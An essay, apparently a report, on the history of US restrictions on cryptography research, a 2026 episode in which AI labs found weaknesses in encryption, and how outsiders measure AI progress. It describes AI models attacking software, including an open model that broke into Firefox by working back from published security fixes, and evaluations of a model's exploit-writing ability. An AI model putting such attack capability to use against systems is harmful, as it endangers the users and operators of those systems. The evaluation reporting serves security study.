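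Davida and Nicolai both complained in public. Davida's university took up his case, and the government withdrew his order in June and Nicolai's in October.

The NSA was reacting to a sudden growth in open research. Until the 1970s, almost everyone who studied codes seriously worked for a government. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a method that let two strangers agree on a secret key over an open line instead of exchanging one in advance. The next summer an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that papers at its upcoming conference might break the export laws. Hellman presented two of his students' papers himself, because Stanford's lawyers thought they could defend a professor more easily than a student.

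Funding gave the NSA another way to influence cryptography research. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, that the NSA wanted to fund part of his research. Adleman objected because he feared the NSA would then be able to classify his results.

### The voluntary scheme of 1981

Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, wanted legal power to review cryptography papers before publication. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a group of academics to discuss the idea with the agency. In February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary scheme. Authors could send their manuscripts to the NSA, which would ask for changes if it saw a danger. An advisory committee would consider disputes, but the author would make the final decision.

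Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He thought that even voluntary restraints would harm research. In practice the scheme restrained very little. Some researchers sent in their papers, the NSA objected to only a few, and anyone could ignore the scheme and publish anyway.

Gregory Breit's committee had more success with nuclear physicists in 1940, probably because the physicists feared a German bomb and could see why their results mattered to building one. Cryptographers in 1981 shared no such fear. Many also believed that banks and ordinary people needed good encryption, so they saw publishing as a way to protect the public.

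### The controls of the 1990s

In the 1990s the US government tried to control encryption software more than research papers. It regulated exports of strong encryption as weapons, and for several years companies could easily get export permission only for products with keys of about 40 bits. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore sold a 128-bit version in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad.

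A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a determined amateur to search. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used idle computers at several institutions to recover the key to one Netscape session in eight days. Three years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

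In 1993 the government also proposed a technical compromise, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a secret algorithm designed by the NSA. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority to listen could combine the halves. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the safeguard meant to enforce this arrangement relied on a 16-bit checksum. A user could defeat it by trying at most 65,536 values, and then make calls the police could not decode. Few people bought the chip, and the government gave up on it.

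Officials often said that critics would change their minds if they could see the classified evidence. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, tested that claim in 1996. Thirteen of the committee's sixteen members obtained clearances and received secret briefings. The committee concluded that the country could reasonably debate cryptography policy without the classified material, and it recommended looser export controls.

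Court cases such as Daniel Bernstein's added to the pressure, and foreign companies were selling the strong encryption that American companies could not export. In January 2000 the government removed most of the export limits. Some of the damage lasted much longer because software kept supporting the weak export keys. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could make many websites and browsers use such a key, then break it in hours on rented computers.

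### How far ahead was the secret work?

Cryptography is one of the few sciences in which historians can compare the dates of secret and public discoveries. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British code-breaking agency, wrote an internal paper arguing that two people could communicate secretly without first sharing a key, but he did not know how to do it. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had recently joined the agency, found a way in November 1973.

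Cocks's method is a special case of RSA, which Adleman, Ron Rivest and Adi Shamir invented at MIT in the spring of 1977. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers into primes. Suppose Alice picks the primes 3 and 11. She publishes their product, 33, and an exponent, 3. To send her the number 4, Bob computes 4<sup>3</sup> = 64 and sends the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 31. Because Alice knows the factors, she can work out a second, private exponent, 7. She computes 31<sup>7</sup>, divides by 33, and gets a remainder of 4. Anyone can factor 33, but nobody has published a practical way to factor the product of two well-chosen primes with several hundred digits each.

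GCHQ was about three and a half years ahead of the public on RSA. It found no practical use for the idea at the time and kept it secret until 1997, by which time companies had built online shopping on MIT's version.

The longest lead on record over public research was in differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers by encrypting many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and comparing the encrypted versions. Differences that appear more often than they would by chance reveal information about the key. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir presented the technique in 1990. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, who had helped IBM design the government's Data Encryption Standard (DES), disclosed that his team had known about it in 1974.

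The NSA knew about the technique too. After talking to the agency, IBM kept its design criteria secret, because publishing them would have revealed an attack that worked against many ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries. IBM had chosen the tables of numbers in DES to resist this attack, but outsiders saw only that the tables were unexplained and that the NSA had approved them, and many suspected a hidden weakness. Biham and Shamir needed about 2<sup>47</sup> chosen messages to break DES.

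Other designers lacked this protection. In 1987 researchers at NTT, the Japanese telephone company, published a cipher called FEAL. Biham and Shamir broke its standard version with about 2,000 chosen messages. If IBM had published what it knew in 1974, NTT would presumably have designed FEAL differently.

Another measurement comes from the NSA's correction of a hash function it had designed, which the government published in 1993. A hash function reduces a file to a short fingerprint, and nobody should be able to find two files with the same one. In 1995 the NSA added one small operation to the design and said that this corrected a flaw, which it did not describe. In 1998 the French researchers Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published an attack on the original that needed about 500,000 times less work than finding two such files should have taken. The attack did not work on the corrected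 version, so they had probably found the same flaw.

| Discovery | Known in secret | Found in public | Lead | How the public learned of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent of RSA | GCHQ, 1973 | 1977 | About 4 years | GCHQ disclosed it in 1997 |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | GCHQ, 1974 | 1976 | About 2 years | GCHQ disclosed it in 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, 1974 | 1990 | 16 years | An IBM designer disclosed it in 1994 |
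| Flaw in the 1993 hash function | NSA, by 1995 | 1998 | At least 3 years | The NSA announced a flaw in 1995 but not its nature |

These few cases cannot give a reliable average lead, because they include only leads that somebody later revealed. A discovery that is still secret could have a much longer lead. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) noted that the last American code-breaking successes documented in detail date from the Second World War. The NSA has employed many mathematicians since then, and outsiders know almost nothing about what they found.

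Public researchers have sometimes been ahead of secret ones, too. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi published linear cryptanalysis, a different attack that breaks DES with about 2<sup>43</sup> known messages. DES resists it less well than it resists differential cryptanalysis, so its designers probably did not know about it in 1974.

### From private reports to a public warning

In 2026 the NSA learned of secret discoveries from the private companies that made them. VandeHei reported that in private talks beginning that summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics relevant to code-breaking. He wrote that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

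Reuters reported that Anthropic's cryptography work had been on hold since October and that Google's came to a near standstill in November (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). Reuters relied on two anonymous sources, only one of whom gave the date for Anthropic. Neither company answered its questions.

On 30 November the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had paused too (Faisal 2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*). On the same day Anthropic published research on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic may have finished this work before October, or the hold may not have covered it. Before publishing, the company had shown the results to outside cryptographers and the government, who found no practical danger to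 systems in use. The results are separate from the weaknesses that the companies reported privately.

The NSA issued its public warning on 2 December, sooner than the companies had expected. It urged owners of the government's classified and military systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. In a separate statement, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office disclosed that American companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". Eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Apple and Microsoft, supported the call to move faster.

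*The New York Times* reported the pause on 3 December. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the story, which also relied on anonymous sources. Weeks earlier, the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop work on the subject and leave any further research to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed the discoveries in their joint statement but did not mention a pause. They wrote, in the present tense, that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release so that defenders have time to act. This may describe their general policy, or some testing may have continued while other research stopped.

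In the statement, the two companies also said they will move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Under an order that President Trump signed in June, federal agencies have until 2030 or 2031 to convert their most important systems and until 2035 to convert the rest. The companies have to take engineers off other work to meet the earlier deadline, so it is better evidence that they are worried than the statement's wording is.

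### The draft rules

Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA was considering lasting restrictions and had already shown its proposals to AI companies. The draft would require clearances for sensitive work, let the NSA see significant results first, and have companies limit their customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in encryption algorithms.

The clearance rule would do the most to change who can work in the field. In 1981 the NSA asked to see a paper after the author had finished the research. Under the draft, the agency could keep a person from starting. A mathematician at an AI company might have to go through an investigation lasting months before asking a model to look for a flaw in a cipher. The rule would presumably also let officials end the work by withdrawing a clearance.

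The NSA both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones. If a company found a weakness in a cipher that foreign governments use and told the NSA first, the agency might want to exploit it before anyone repaired it. Government officials make such choices through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which they weigh the benefit of telling the public about a security flaw against the benefit of using it. Soghoian thinks this process favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption.

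He also raised the possibility that the NSA had already known about the weaknesses reported in 2026. He argued that if it had kept quiet in order to use them, the country had lost years in which it could have replaced its encryption calmly. There is no public evidence that the NSA did this. A similar accusation followed the 2014 discovery of Heartbleed, a serious bug in widely used encryption software. Bloomberg reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the NSA had exploited Heartbleed for at least two years, and the agency denied it.

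Anthropic and OpenAI have partly adopted the rule on customers. In their joint statement, they promised stronger safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Because the promise covers only widely used cryptography, a student who has invented a cipher could still ask a model to attack it, which is how designers learn. A broader filter would also block engineers who want to check the encryption in their own products, since a request to test a system can look exactly like a request to break it.

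Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be formal requirements, how the government would impose them, which agency would enforce them or how many people they would cover. The Commerce Department, not the NSA, has traditionally controlled exports of encryption technology. Mark and Scher found no law that lets an agency classify private AI research in general, and the NSA would need some legal basis if a company refused to cooperate.

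So far the NSA may not need a new law to restrict research. The 1981 scheme relied on hundreds of academics to send the agency their papers, though they gained little by doing so and lost nothing if they didn't. In 2026 the agency had to persuade only three companies, all of which want the government's goodwill. Export controls had taken two of Anthropic's products off the market for nineteen days that summer. A request to a few large companies can therefore stop more research than a voluntary scheme for a whole profession.

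The same approach would work less well against people outside those companies. A professor could keep looking for weaknesses with a freely available model unless the rules also covered universities. The best models that anyone can download are some months behind the leading American ones, so the professor would probably find less, but that gap would not keep a weakness hidden for long.

### Who should decide

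Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the government's role in an episode of *The a16z Show* broadcast on 6 December. The podcast belongs to Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders had objected strongly to the idea that officials might restrict mathematics. Altman called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and encryption "a little bit of special case", according to the Reuters story in Geo News. He thought the government was right to decide how companies do such work and who sees the results.

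The day before, Altman's company had endorsed a rather different point in a joint statement with Anthropic. The statement cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for helping to found modern cryptographic theory. The two positions are compatible, because a company could accept the NSA's authority to decide and still tell the agency that a long pause is a mistake.

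In a Fortune article, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supported caution about publishing discoveries but opposed slowing legitimate research, because people trust a cipher only after many experts have tried and failed to break it. She wanted people to have time to repair systems before anyone published a dangerous attack, and she welcomed cooperation between laboratories, security agencies and academic cryptographers. She also doubted that a few laboratories, or one country, could keep a mathematical discovery to themselves.

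Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject, which the magazine disclosed: she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells products based on advanced encryption. That may make her more optimistic about cryptography, but it gives her no obvious reason to want weaknesses to stay hidden. The history also supports her, since FEAL's designers could have protected their cipher against differential cryptanalysis if they had known about it.

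Her distinction leaves a practical problem, because a laboratory that continues the research will accumulate attacks that it cannot publish and that are worth stealing. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared this kind of theft by China. If a laboratory's security is poor, an adversary may steal a discovery sooner than it could have made the discovery itself. An official who believes this could agree with everything Goldwasser says about open science and still want the work to stop until the laboratory is secure.

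Soghoian thinks the restrictions will fail regardless of the laboratories' security. He told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not, and that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". The history of independent discovery supports him. GCHQ and the Stanford and MIT researchers arrived at nearly the same ideas within a few years of each other, and Biham and Shamir eventually rediscovered what IBM had found. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses within months of each other, though they have not disclosed whether these were the same ones.

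A temporary secret can still be useful. IBM and the NSA kept theirs for sixteen years. Since the companies plan to convert their own systems by mid-2027, even a six-month delay would help them. The NSA has a stronger case for a short pause while people replace the affected encryption than for permanent clearances, which would still restrict research after the replacement was complete.

The delay also gives China time to catch up. One of Reuters' sources calculated that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The 90 days refer to the models' general ability, so they don't show that another month would erase the American lead in this field. Anthropic has also kept improving its models during the pause, and its researchers may quickly recover some of the lost time with a better model when they resume.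 Still, the comparison suggests that the NSA has little time.

Researchers from other countries have a more personal objection. One source told Reuters that the government might classify the work of some non-American cryptographers and then forbid them to read it. The government normally gives clearances only to US citizens. AI companies employ specialists from all over the world, so they would have to ask for exemptions or give the most important research to Americans.

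In 1987, at the US Army's request, the Patent Office ordered three researchers at the Weizmann Institute in Israel to keep their work secret. Amos Fiat, Uriel Feige and Adi Shamir had applied for a US patent on a way to prove one's identity without revealing any secret, which built on earlier work by Goldwasser and two colleagues. They had done the research in Israel and had already presented it at conferences. The government soon withdrew the order, after the NSA itself reportedly intervened. A similar decision about work inside an American company would be harder to undo, because the researchers might have no copy of their results and no public lecture to point to.

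### What outsiders could work out

Nobody in authority named an affected algorithm in the first week of December. The public knew that the weaknesses were mathematical, that they had always been there, and that AI had found them without a quantum computer. The joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI also disclosed that the post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Readers could infer that the problem lay somewhere in the older methods those standards are meant to replace, as Ma (2026) did in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*.

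It was much harder to tell how serious the problem was. On 2 December the NSA told operators of classified systems to hurry, but it said in its joint statement with the two other offices that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The two messages could be consistent, because replacing encryption takes years and an adversary can record encrypted messages now and read them later. A weakness that nobody can exploit today may therefore still justify urgent work. But many readers found one document alarming and the other reassuring.

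The agency added to the confusion with technical guidance telling operators to remove several encryption methods that the government does not approve for its most sensitive systems (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). It did not say that anyone had broken those methods. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used encryption software, still tried to infer the hidden discovery from the methods the NSA had singled out. Chabaud and Joux had a better clue in the 1990s, because they could compare the flawed hash function with the corrected one and see exactly what the NSA had changed.

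People who had been briefed, or might have been, gave conflicting impressions. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company knew of something it could not fully disclose, which he called "a big deal". He told Nolan (2026), in *‘This isn’t over’*, that the week's scare was only the start. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advice and called the move to new encryption a strategic priority, not an emergency. Other experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption.

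The cryptographer Bruce Schneier repeated a trusted source's claim that one common method was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. They call a cipher broken if any attack is faster than trying every key. An attack that needs 2<sup>126</sup> steps against a 128-bit cipher qualifies because it is four times faster than a full search, yet no computer could ever finish it. Without knowing the number of steps, a reader could not tell whether Schneier's source was describing a disaster or a result of interest mainly to specialists.

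The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets encryption standards for civilian use, might have settled the matter but issued only a short statement on 3 December. It expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards and promised an earlier date for retiring the older ones. Soghoian complained that the statement named no algorithm and did not seem to address the private discoveries. He understood that the experts who knew the details had promised to keep them secret and would lose access to further information if they disclosed them.

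Rumours spread that Anthropic had broken a major cipher. Others had been saying since the week before that AI was close to solving P versus NP, the open problem of whether every puzzle with an easily checked solution also has an easily found one. A positive answer could in principle undermine most encryption. By 5 December a US official felt obliged to tell reporters that "the world is not ending" and that nobody needed to hoard food (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). That day the White House circulated the companies' statement and one from the director of national intelligence to try to present a consistent message.

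Investors had even less information. Bitcoin depends on encryption to prove who owns each coin, so a serious weakness could let a thief spend other people's money. On 3 December bitcoin's price fell by about 13%, to as little as $50,926, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026). An analyst at the investment firm CoinShares attributed much of the selling to the NSA's warning. Two days later bitcoin was below $41,000, about half its price on 4 November, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026). Shares in cybersecurity companies rose.

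Bitcoin's price is weak evidence of what the laboratories had found. The reported figures imply that bitcoin was worth about $82,000 on 4 November and about $58,500 just before the fall of 3 December, so more than half of the month's loss came before the market reacted to the warning. Rumours about AI and encryption may have caused some of that earlier loss, but there were other causes. Mawson (2026), in *Bitcoin buckles as AI rattles encryption*, cites a $6.3 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October, uncertainty about US regulation and the prospect of tighter monetary policy.

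Even the part of the fall that followed the warning does not show that traders thought bitcoin's encryption was already broken, because investors who fully believed the government's reassurances had another reason to sell. No central authority runs the network, which could make it slow to adopt new encryption, and the bank Standard Chartered halved its forecast for bitcoin's 2027 price to $100,000 for that reason.

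## What outside observers could still learn about AI progress

The experts who tried to guess which cipher had a weakness in December 2026 had little evidence except a few official statements. People who follow the general pace of AI progress have more. They can test the models that companies sell, count chips, photograph data centres and read company accounts. A government that classified frontier research would cut off some of this evidence. If it made only training methods secret, companies could still sell models built with them. If it also kept the models inside a closed project, outsiders would lose their most direct evidence of what the best AI can do.

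### Tests of released models

Researchers usually measure a model with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous best. Scores have risen faster since late 2024, when laboratories added reasoning to their models, and Fable 5.2 scored above even that faster trend.

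The group also publishes how sure it is about each comparison. For example, it gave OpenAI's Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

A rule that classified only training methods would still allow outside benchmarking, because testers don't need to know how a developer built a model. But outsiders can't benchmark a model that never leaves the laboratory. If the best models stopped reaching customers, an index of benchmark results would cover only the models still on sale, and its trend would describe the public market instead of the frontier.

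### Checking a company's claim

Some models are announced but not released to the public. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release, and gave it to selected organizations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Most people could not test the model, and some suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating the model's abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) brought together all the public evidence its researchers could find.

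They began by separating two skills in Anthropic's claim. An attacker must first find a weakness in software and then write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. A model might have improved greatly at one and only slightly at the other.

For exploits, the researchers combined results from about fifteen benchmarks into a cyber version of their index. The results came from public leaderboards, Anthropic's and OpenAI's own reports, and outside testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* had already described a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. On the cyber index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

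The review also explained why some people had thought the two models were equally good. Testers had run several benchmarks on an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version Anthropic's partners received. Other benchmarks were too easy to show a difference between the models.

The evidence on finding weaknesses was less clear. No suitable benchmark was hard enough, so the researchers counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organizations had recorded. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. A better model could explain the increase, but so could the credits, worth up to $100 million, that Project Glasswing offered for using Anthropic's models. The developers of curl, a heavily audited program, had already checked it for flaws with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity,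 and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Anthropic was right about exploits, but that the size of the practical advance in finding weaknesses was uncertain.

The review relied partly on scores from Anthropic, the company whose claim it was checking, and the researchers had to read other figures off published charts. Still, they had enough independent results to confirm half of the claim and question the other half. If the government had classified Mythos Preview's test results, the researchers would have lost most of the benchmark evidence. They would still have had the vulnerability records, because software makers publish flaws when they fix them. But a reader who had never heard of Mythos Preview would not have known whether the spike in those records came from a new model, a larger budget or a change in how companies report flaws.

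### Training details and prices

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by comparing how much computation it took to train two models that perform equally well. This works only if developers disclose the amount of computation or reveal enough for others to estimate it.

AI companies disclose less than they used to. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In mid-2026, however, the largest training run it knew of was still Grok 4's, which used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. xAI had released that model in July 2025. Had the trend continued, the largest run a year later would have used about 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company did such a run without announcing it or companies spent their computing power on something else.

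Classification would end the disclosures that American companies still make, such as Meta's claim of a tenfold saving. Researchers could keep studying older methods and the papers that foreign developers publish. They could also repeat small experiments, though these are a poor guide to what happens at the frontier.

Outside observers could still track prices for as long as companies sold their models, but a closed government project would have no prices to track. According to Epoch AI, the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. In the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) summarized research that found prices falling faster for AI than for any earlier transformative technology. Like Aschenbrenner's comparison of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, these figures reflect other causes as well as new methods.

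### Chips, electricity and buildings

Companies can hide an algorithm more easily than a building that uses as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI uses the main chipmakers' financial documents to estimate how much computing power the world is adding. It spreads the sales from each reporting period evenly across the dates in that period and multiplies the number of each type of chip by its specifications.

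By this method, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, down from about sixfold growth in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. Bogaart and colleagues add that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

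Raw computing power can understate what chips can do. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew nearly twice as much as its computing power, which rose 2.6-fold. An observer who counted only operations per second would have missed much of that increase.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a public database, covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI computing power. Researchers find the sites through news reports and satellite images, then look for building permits and company disclosures. In November 2026 the largest was Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, with about 1,037 megawatts available to its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis had 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site at Abilene had 824. For comparison, San Diego uses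 about 800 megawatts on average.

Researchers can check these estimates against one another. In June 2026 Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at a minimum of about 830 megawatts, in line with an expansion that the company behind it had described in a stock market filing. The cooling equipment visible at the site could support about 850 megawatts, and the turbines about 900. Faking the cooling equipment would have been harder than misstating plans in the filing.

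This approach also works when owners don't want to cooperate. Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) raised the possibility that Chinese owners had become more secretive, but concluded that this had not affected its coverage. Trade statistics can also reveal transactions that buyers and sellers conceal. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling.

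The US government could make outside observation harder by classifying its own chip purchases and the permits for its sites, or by paying satellite companies not to sell certain pictures. In 2001 it bought exclusive rights to one commercial satellite's images of Afghanistan. A similar deal would achieve less today because many foreign companies also sell images, and it would not hide the information in chipmakers' financial accounts.

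This evidence has a greater weakness, which is that it shows how much computing power exists but not how it is used. A satellite can't distinguish a training run from millions of people using a chatbot. Colossus 2 alone serves Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the software company Cursor, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Epoch AI also thinks that most AI computing power probably isn't used for frontier AI. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes how it estimated OpenAI's share by converting the company's disclosed total power capacity into chips, assuming that OpenAI's purchases resembled Nvidia's overall sales. OpenAI disclosed that capacity voluntarily and could stop publishing it at any time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that several groups now track data centres from space, although there is no baseline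 assessment of the method's capabilities and limits.

### Could the government hide a Manhattan Project for AI?

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates how much computing power a national project could gather by the end of 2027. It assumes that the government would pool private companies' chips and spend about $244 billion a year, the same share of the economy as the Apollo programme at its peak.

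They made the estimate in two ways. First, they calculated that three years of spending at that level, with chip performance per dollar improving by 30% a year, would buy enough chips for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations. Second, they extended the trend in Nvidia's sales, which gave the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips and a run of 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations. They settled on 2 × 10<sup>29</sup>, roughly 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4 and about two years ahead of the existing trend.

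Such a run would need 7.4 gigawatts at one site, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought the government could find the electricity, since companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. They were less sure about the chips and the engineering. A war over Taiwan could interrupt the supply of chips, demand on this scale would raise their price, and engineers would need time for trial runs before attempting something so much larger. The estimate dates from July 2025, so a project that started now could not meet the estimated schedule.

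Berg and Ho did not specify how secret the project would be. A 7.4-gigawatt site would be about seven times the size of New Carlisle, and satellite analysts would see it. But the government could spread the work over many sites, and it could start without building anything. Berg and Ho calculated that pooling existing chips would by itself give the largest project four to five times as much computing power. Satellite images would not reveal this change, so observers would have to learn from contracts or employees that a single project now controlled the data centres.

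### Money, hiring and leaks

Company accounts show what customers will pay for AI and how much companies are investing in its future. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would together soon spend more cash on equipment and buildings than their operations brought in. Such companies need outside investors, who will want to know what they are funding. Under secrecy, the companies would still need those investors but might be able to tell them less. US securities law already lets an agency head with the president's authority exempt a company from ordinary bookkeeping rules on national security matters. If the government became the main customer, observers could still find its total spending in a budget, though perhaps only under a vague heading.

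Spending inside a laboratory can reveal more. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. This is some of the best public evidence of how quickly AI is taking over AI research, although it measures use rather than results. A classified project would have a strong reason to withhold such a figure, because a rival could use it to judge the project's pace.

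Job advertisements reveal which problems a company is working on, and professional profiles show who has moved where. If an AI laboratory suddenly advertised for chip designers with Top Secret clearances, a reader could guess that it was working on chips for a classified project. Officials can ask people with clearances to keep their profiles vague. Missing information can also be a clue, as it was when Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on fission had stopped appearing, but it cannot show how far the work has progressed.

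Leaks sometimes fill that gap. If people hadn't talked to reporters, the public would not know about the pause in cryptography research or the unnamed models that the administration held back. But leakers choose what to disclose, usually for a reason. An employee who is frightened by a new model is more likely to call a journalist than one who finds it disappointing, so leaks probably overstate the typical result. Classification would raise the penalty for talking from a lost job to a possible prison sentence. The people who still talked might be those with the most serious concerns, or merely the least cautious.

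### Foreign models as a lower bound

The US government cannot classify a model that a Chinese company has already published. In October 2026 Epoch AI judged that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was the best open model at hacking. It matched what the leading closed models could do six or seven months earlier.

Anyone can test such a model thoroughly. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the developers of the web browser Firefox had published but not yet delivered to users. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the model worked backwards from the fixes and broke into six recent versions of the browser without human help, at about $1,000 each, but failed against Chrome.

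If American laboratories are ahead, a secret American project can presumably do at least as much as the best open model. Open models therefore give observers a lower bound on the project's capabilities, which rises as those models improve. To estimate the frontier, observers also need to know the gap between the open models and the leading ones, which they can measure only while the leading models are public. If American models became secret and Chinese models then improved more slowly, progress might have slowed everywhere, or secrecy might be keeping useful American research from Chinese laboratories.

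The secrecy itself might also weaken the lower bound. Developers who rely on distillation could not imitate a model that is not for sale. The Chinese government could also decide to keep its companies' best models private.

### How delays and hidden factors distort an estimate

As a hypothetical example, suppose that the length of task an AI can complete doubles every four months, and that the public sees each model a year late. The length doubles three times in that year, so the best secret model can complete tasks eight times (2 × 2 × 2) as long as the newest public model can. If the public model can manage eight hours of work, the secret one can manage 64.

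A reader who knew about the one-year delay and the four-month doubling time could correct the published figure by multiplying it by eight. But if the pace inside the laboratories had increased to one doubling every three months, the correct factor would be sixteen, and the public record would not reflect the change for a year. The correction therefore fails in the case that matters most, when AI has begun to speed up its own development. At the original pace, observers who relied on open models six or seven months behind the frontier would underestimate the frontier by a factor of about three.

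Suppose that the computing power outsiders can see grows 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales have, and that secret improvements make training between twofold and tenfold more efficient each year. Effective computing power, the product of the two, would then grow between 5-fold and 25-fold a year.

| After two years | Slow hidden progress | Fast hidden progress |
|---|---|---|
| Visible computing power | 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 | 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 |
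| Hidden efficiency | 2 × 2 = 4 | 10 × 10 = 100 |
| Effective computing power | 25 | 625 |

An observer with perfect data on chips still could not tell whether effective computing power had grown 25-fold or 625-fold. Better satellite pictures would not help, because all of the uncertainty is about how much methods have improved. Even that range is fairly narrow. Anson Ho's 80% interval for annual efficiency gains ran from twofold to fiftyfold, and a fiftyfold gain would raise the upper figure to 15,625-fold.

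### Forecasts made in the open

Even with the evidence now available, most people have misjudged the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting political events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it.

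Some forecasts of AI progress were far too low. In August 2025 Todd predicted, as a member of a forecasting panel, that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He was more bullish than most of the panel. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one, which its AI agents had found. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027.

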